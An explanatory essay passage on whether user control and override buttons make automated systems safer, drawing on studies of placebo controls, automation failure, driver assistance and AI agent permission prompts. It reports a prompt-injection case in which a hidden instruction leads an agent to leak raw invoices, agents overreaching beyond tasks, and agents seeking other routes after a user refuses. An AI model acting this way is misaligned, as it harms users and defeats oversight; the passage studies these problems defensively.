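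A company can't use satisfaction to prove that its customers have effective control. If residents are happier after the company adds an override button to their heating, the button may work, or they may only believe that it does. To find out, the company has to press the button and measure whether the temperature changes.

The effect may be much smaller than it first appeared. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) partly repeated the experiment with 762 people drawn from across the US population. Each browsed a feed for a minute with a working slider, a fake one, a button that swapped the top two threads, or no control. On the original scale, the largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points. Further experiments with regular Twitter users also found little difference.

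Hsu and colleagues suggest an explanation. The original feed showed only ten posts at a time, so even the fake slider was useful because moving it brought up new ones. Their own feed kept loading posts as people scrolled.

Participants who used a slider may still have felt slightly more in control. The estimated chance of a high rating for feeling in control rose from 8 to 12 per cent among those who used the fake slider, and the estimate for the working slider was no higher. But only 28 per cent of people with the fake slider touched it, which helps explain why the average for the whole group hardly changed.

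Choice alone may not create the illusion of control. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which choosing between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted. A slider could still have a placebo effect, because a label such as "popularity" leads people to expect that moving it will help, and they have no such reason to expect this from choosing a lottery ticket. Hsu and colleagues also think people's expectations of the slider are the most likely cause.

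### When is a fake control deceptive or dangerous?

Some buttons meant to close lift doors or request a green light at a crossing do nothing. People tolerate them because little depends on them. The doors close anyway, and the light changes on its normal cycle.

The deception in a fake control matters if the user would act differently knowing the control was fake. Hsu and colleagues describe a similar test in US consumer law, which covers claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Facebook, for example, had a setting that seemed to restrict personal data to friends but still shared it with the apps those friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. A home camera that kept recording in "privacy mode" would be just as deceptive, because its owner might undress in front of it, thinking it was off.

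A dummy stop button on a moving machine can get the user hurt. Someone who presses one on a warehouse robot may wait for the robot to stop instead of jumping aside. She would be safer with no button, because she would know that she had to move.

Manufacturers are unlikely to fit dummy stop buttons on purpose, but a working control can become a placebo by accident if a wire breaks, the network fails, or a supplier changes the settings remotely. If the button lights up at every press, users will believe that their commands have reached the machine. The light should come on only when the machine confirms the command, and the display should show a failure if no confirmation arrives. The locked thermostats in Colorado were a related case.

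The strongest defence of fake controls is that the user might approve of the deception. Hsu and colleagues imagine a platform that quietly ignores a request for more dieting videos from someone with an eating disorder. In an assistive home, a carer might want to give a man with dementia a heating dial that does nothing, because he keeps turning the real one up to a dangerous temperature. But a real dial with a safe upper limit would protect him just as well, and he could still make the room warmer when he was cold. If he turned a fake dial because he was freezing, his complaint would also go unnoticed.

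### When people would rather not decide

People don't always want control, even when it is real. In earlier experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, most participants chose to rely entirely on an algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance, but turned away from it after seeing it make mistakes. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that people already take advice from algorithms on routes, films, partners and investments, which seems at odds with a general distrust of them. In its experiments, laypeople gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

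A buyer who has never seen an autonomous system fail may be happy to leave everything to it, and want control only after its first bad mistake. A survey before the purchase would miss this change, as would an experiment in which the system always works.

Control also takes effort. If the resident of an automated home has to approve 20 actions a day and each takes her 15 seconds, she spends about 30 hours a year on approvals. If she refuses only one action in a thousand, she refuses about seven a year and spends more than four hours on approvals for each refusal. This is worthwhile if refusing prevents a wrong dose of medicine, but not if it only keeps a lamp from turning on. Some of the older adults interviewed about the medication system preferred full automation partly for this reason.

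In the follow-up experiments by Hsu and colleagues, participants who had a slider but didn't use it reported feeling more in control, but they were no more satisfied with the feed. This only partly supports the idea, suggested by research on household energy, that people value a control they never use. Hsu and colleagues consider the result inconclusive.

Yet people sometimes pay to keep control. In a 2014 experiment by David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler, participants could bet on their own answer to a quiz question or on somebody else's. On average, they gave up 8 to 15 per cent of their expected earnings to rely on themselves. So someone may want to make an important decision themselves even when another person would probably decide better, but gladly delegate many trivial ones.

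Concern about blame can make people more or less willing to take control. In an experiment published in 2012, Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let participants divide money unfairly or delegate the decision to someone else. When the delegate chose the unfair division, the people who lost out punished mainly the delegate. The delegates were people, but a manager might hope for the same protection from software. An engineer who follows a software recommendation before a power outage can blame the software, while one who overrides it has to defend her own judgment.

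Reputation can have the opposite effect. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models a workplace where the employer can't directly observe how skilled each worker is. If everyone used the algorithm efficiently, only highly skilled workers would ever override it, so an override would signal skill. Less skilled workers would then have a reason to override it too, to look better than they are, so efficient use can't last. This argument about incentives is theoretical, but it gives a reason for overriding an algorithm other than disliking machines.

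An employer can't tell how well staff accept a system by counting how often they override it. A low count may mean that the software is good, that correcting it takes too long, or that the last person to override it got into trouble. The employer could compare the counts before and after promising that nobody will be punished for a reasonable override. If the count rises sharply, fear was part of the reason it had been low.

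## Does user control increase safety?

An override that makes people more willing to use a machine can still make the machine more dangerous. Users sometimes correct a system that is wrong and sometimes overrule one that is right. An override prevents more harm than it causes if

*e · d · L1 > (1 − e) · w · L2*

where

- *e* is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong
- *d* is the share of those wrong decisions that users notice and correct in time
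- *L1* is the average harm that such a correction prevents
- *w* is the share of the system's right decisions that users overrule
- *L2* is the average harm that overruling a right decision causes.

Mistakes that users miss don't appear in the formula, because they do the same harm with or without an override.

Suppose a system is wrong 1 per cent of the time, users correct 60 per cent of its mistakes, and the two kinds of harm are equally bad. The table shows what happens in 10,000 decisions.

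| | w = 1% | w = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 60 | 60 |
| Right decisions | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Right decisions overruled | 99 | about 50 |
| Effect of the override | 39 more harmful outcomes | about 10 fewer |

User control reduces safety if users overrule more than about 0.6 per cent of the machine's correct decisions. This limit falls as the machine improves. If the machine is wrong only once in 1,000 decisions, the limit is 0.06 per cent, so a user who overrules one correct decision in 1,000, which was previously within the limit, now does more harm than good.

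However, needless stops and missed stops rarely do equal harm. Pressing a warehouse robot's stop button needlessly wastes a minute of work, while failing to press it when necessary can result in a worker losing her foot. If the injury is 200 times as bad as the delay, the button in this example does more good than harm no matter how often people press it without cause. This conclusion may not hold for a control that shuts off a district's electricity, because using it by mistake can itself do serious harm.

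In the formula, *e* is fixed, but it may rise if a manufacturer relies on users to catch mistakes, as the controllability ratings in ISO 26262 allow.

### What does transparency change?

Ideally, a more transparent interface raises *d* and lowers *w*, because it helps users tell good decisions from bad ones. An interface that only makes users more suspicious raises both.

Research on AI software agents provides figures for both terms. These agents use a language model to carry out tasks such as sending files or buying tickets. They act on data and accounts rather than in physical space, but many ask permission before each step, so researchers can count what people allow and refuse.

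Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user can see the problem only if she knows how the agent made the file.

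Eighty volunteers each used one of four interfaces to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The last two interfaces contained the same facts, but one listed them chronologically and the other combined the relevant ones into a statement of what the action would do. The fourth column below applies the results to a system that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. It shows how many times worse a missed mistake must be than a needless refusal for user approval to be worthwhile.

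| Interface | Unsafe requests refused (d) | Harmless requests refused (w) | Break-even L1 ÷ L2 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 18 | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 17 | 23 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 18 | 39 s |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 18 | 33 s |

People given more information refused more of the system's mistakes and more of its correct actions, in almost the same proportion, so the break-even point hardly moved. The extra information was still worth providing if mistakes do serious harm. If a missed mistake is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, the fullest interface prevents about two thirds more harm, on balance, than the short description.

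Only 20 people used each interface, and the difference between the last two could be due to chance. The arrangement by consequence made no difference when the danger depended on several earlier steps. People are probably more alert when half the requests are unsafe than when one in a hundred is, so the fourth column likely makes all four interfaces look better than they are.

### How well do people perform when automation fails?

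The value of *d* depends on whether a person can still do the task when the machine fails to do it properly. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, from systems that only collect information to systems that choose and carry out actions. The studies seldom reported effect sizes, so Onnasch's team ranked the conditions within each study by degree of automation and by results, then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how closely the two rankings agree. Tau ranges from −1, if more automation always went with worse results, to 1, if it always went with better results.

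| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore helped people while it worked but left them worse off when it failed. The second effect is less certain, because three of the nine experiments found no decline after a failure, and two of the eleven experiments on situation awareness found that automation improved it.

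The contrast was sharpest in six experiments that compared systems that analyse information with systems that also recommend or choose an action. In these experiments, tau was +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people stay more aware of the situation when they choose an action themselves than when they only receive a recommendation. They advise keeping people involved in decisions wherever a failure would be serious. However, few of the six experiments measured what happened after a failure, so the −0.90 is uncertain.

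Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who doubt such predictions, argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and they prefer to derive design principles from observing complex ones. But the recorded accidents fit the pattern. For example, the drivers in the two BlueCruise crashes had stopped watching the road after long periods in which the car drove without their help.

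More automation may still be safer overall. If a system fails once in 10,000 hours, an operator who performs slightly better with it during the other 9,999 may prevent more harm than she causes by responding slowly to the failure.

### Do people improve on a machine's decisions?

A second body of research tests whether a person who has the final say does better than the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. In over 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person received the AI's suggestion and then made the decision, so they could in effect override the AI.

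The effect sizes here are Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The result depended heavily on which one that was. The combination beat both when the person was better alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, involving a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

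One experiment used the same design for several tasks, and its AI was right 73 per cent of the time in two of them.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the bird task, the AI was wrong in 27 per cent of cases and people raised accuracy by 17 points, so they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of its mistakes. In the review task, people introduced more mistakes than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. The demand planners described earlier did best in similar circumstances, when they had information that the forecasting program lacked.

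The pattern also holds for newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures for this second analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Its results agree with those of the first, more conventional analysis, which makes a large error less likely.

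The first analysis found that it made no significant difference whether the AI explained its suggestions, but the second found that people gained more from AI that did. The second also found better results when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. Too few experiments in the first analysis divided tasks this way to judge the effect. Both findings come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between those experiments may be responsible.

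These studies measure accuracy, speed and quality, and they count every mistake according to the task's own scale. A safety engineer cares more about which mistakes people catch. Average accuracy doesn't capture the value of a supervisor who lowers it slightly but stops the one decision that would have killed someone.

### Safety systems that act without asking

The strongest evidence against user control comes from automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control, both of which act without the driver's consent. Stability control compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going. If the car starts to skid, the system brakes individual wheels to turn the car back in the direction the driver is steering.

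In a 2010 study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Charles Farmer estimated that stability control reduced a car's risk of a fatal crash by about a third, and of a fatal single-vehicle crash by about half. Newer comparisons are hard to make because the United States has required the system on new cars since the 2012 model year, which leaves few similar cars without it.

A group of carmakers that shares data with NHTSA reported in 2025 that automatic emergency braking cut crashes into the vehicle ahead by 49 per cent. The reduction rose from 46 per cent in 2015–2017 models to 52 per cent in 2021–2023 models. The version that detects pedestrians cut frontal crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by only 9 per cent.

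An earlier study by Jessica Cicchino, also of the Insurance Institute, is directly relevant to user control because some of the cars only warned the driver of a collision, leaving the decision to her, while others also braked automatically.

| System | Fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead | Fewer such crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 27% | 20% |
| Warning and automatic braking | 50% | 56% |

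Giving drivers information helped, but braking for them helped about twice as much, and almost three times as much in cases where people were hurt. Buyers chose these cars, so some of the gap may reflect differences between drivers, though it is hard to see why careful drivers would all prefer the version that brakes.

These results show that requiring a person to approve a machine's actions does not always make it safer. In the last second before a crash, *d* is close to zero, because drivers take more than two seconds on average just to resume control. Requiring approval at that point would have the same effect as removing the system.

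Stability control and emergency braking are weaker evidence about machines that run for hours. With stability control, the driver keeps steering and watching the road, so she stays in practice and never has to take over. It also gives her more control, because it makes the car go where she points it. Emergency braking acts for only a second or two, and afterward she just continues what she was already doing. On many cars she can still cancel it by steering or pressing the accelerator hard.

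When a car steers itself for long periods, the driver behaves differently. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported little evidence that partial driving automation prevents crashes, although cars with it usually also have automatic emergency braking. This suggests that adding more automatic action is not enough by itself to make cars safer.

Limiting a system to brief, narrow interventions isn't enough to make it safe either. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX also acted in short bursts and had one job, but it relied on a single faulty sensor and kept acting after the pilots had countered it. Emergency braking is set to act only at a very high confidence level, which keeps needless braking rare but is also why Ford's system didn't brake for the stationary cars. The designer decides for the driver how to balance needless braking against failures to brake, and a driver who doesn't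 know what the designer chose may rely on the system to brake when it won't.

### Do people still read approval prompts?

Programmers who use AI agents may get dozens of permission requests a day. They are better placed to judge such requests than most people who live with autonomous systems, and several companies and researchers have recorded how they respond.

The largest body of data comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. This proves little by itself, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99 per cent if 99 commands in 100 were harmless.

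Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose by approving. The announcement reports *d* but not *w*, the rate at which the check blocked harmless commands in this experiment. Even so, frequent prompts would look like a strong safeguard only if the true catch rate were far higher than the reported 5 per cent.

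In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these and allowed 94 per cent of the actions the task required.

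| Study | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% |
| Anthropic, all testers | One per session | 14% |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | One per session | About 5% |

The table can't isolate a cause because the studies differ in too many ways. For example, Yan's participants read plain descriptions, while Anthropic's testers read computer commands. But people also tend to miss what they rarely see, as they did with rare hazards in road scenes, and dangers are rarer in real use than in any of these experiments.

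Poorly worded approval requests are one reason user control can fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows anything the script contains.

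### Interrupting and delegating

Many users turn off or bypass permission prompts. In June 2026, 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that allow certain commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, shows how users' control of agents changes with experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Over the same range, interruptions rose from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

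Anthropic reads this as a change in how people supervise, from checking each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who don't approve each step can correct the agent only by interrupting it, so interruptions would rise even if they paid no more attention. The reasons for interrupting were also mostly mundane. In 32 per cent of cases users supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data don't show how many dangerous actions users stopped or missed.

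*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. It also notes that when a user refuses a request, agents tend to look for another way to reach the same goal. If the user objected to the goal and not just the method, her refusal hasn't stopped the agent from pursuing it.

Yan also tested letting people set rules beforehand, an option that households with automated heating valued. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action.

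The rules themselves allowed few overreaching actions. Participants chose "ask" for 81 per cent of the rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, 133 had a participant's approval. Perhaps people who have set a rule assume that whatever reaches them has already passed some test, though the experiment can't confirm this. Yan also added participants to this group after the original random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

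Fewer and larger decisions may hold people's attention better. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of single commands. Many of those rejections are surely about taste or efficiency rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting an automatic monitor block clear violations and sending people only the cases it can't settle, along with a statement of what evidence is missing. In their tests, the monitor cut the share of runs in which one agent carried out unsafe actions from 43 to 5 per cent without any human help, though the agent also completed slightly less legitimate work.

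Requests for approval should therefore be rare in an assistive home or a control room. If a resident has pressed "yes" fifty times this week, her next press is poor evidence that she agreed.

### What nobody has measured

Very few field studies have given some users more control than others and then counted injuries. Serious injuries are too rare for small trials to detect a difference reliably. Suppose one user in 1,000 is seriously hurt each year, and a better override would halve that rate. A trial would need about 47,000 users in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could estimate the effect of stability control by comparing millions of cars that had it with millions that didn't. Nobody has comparable records of which users could override a machine, when they did so, and what happened next.

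Much of the case for control therefore rests on accident reports, which leave out the successes. Investigators study the flight on which the crew failed to correct the automation, and seldom the many on which a pilot corrected it and told no one. Accident reports are very useful for showing how a design can mislead people, but they can't be used to estimate *d* because they don't record how many failures users caught. Nor can they be used to estimate *w*, because nobody files a report when a driver brakes needlessly but causes no crash.

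Simulators can supply both terms, but participants are alert and in no danger. Other studies measure workload, glances or feelings instead of accidents, but even these measures can give unclear results. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some earlier studies found an unsuitable workload with partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

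The feeling of control is a particularly doubtful substitute for safety. In Yan's experiment, participants felt firmly in control under every design, including the one that let the most overreach through. Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the loss of that feeling as a harm in itself and rate it on a scale modelled on ISO 26262. Anxiety in a driverless car is worth preventing, but they tested their method by having analysts apply it and comment on it. Their results therefore concern whether engineers can use the method, not whether it makes passengers safer.

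Manufacturers could supply some of the missing evidence. A carmaker that updates its cars remotely could send two reasonable versions of a takeover warning to randomly chosen halves of its fleet, then compare how often drivers respond in time, brake unnecessarily, and crash. Timely responses and unnecessary braking are common enough to compare within months, and would provide estimates of *d* and *w* from ordinary roads. The company would have to publish the results even if its preferred version did worse.
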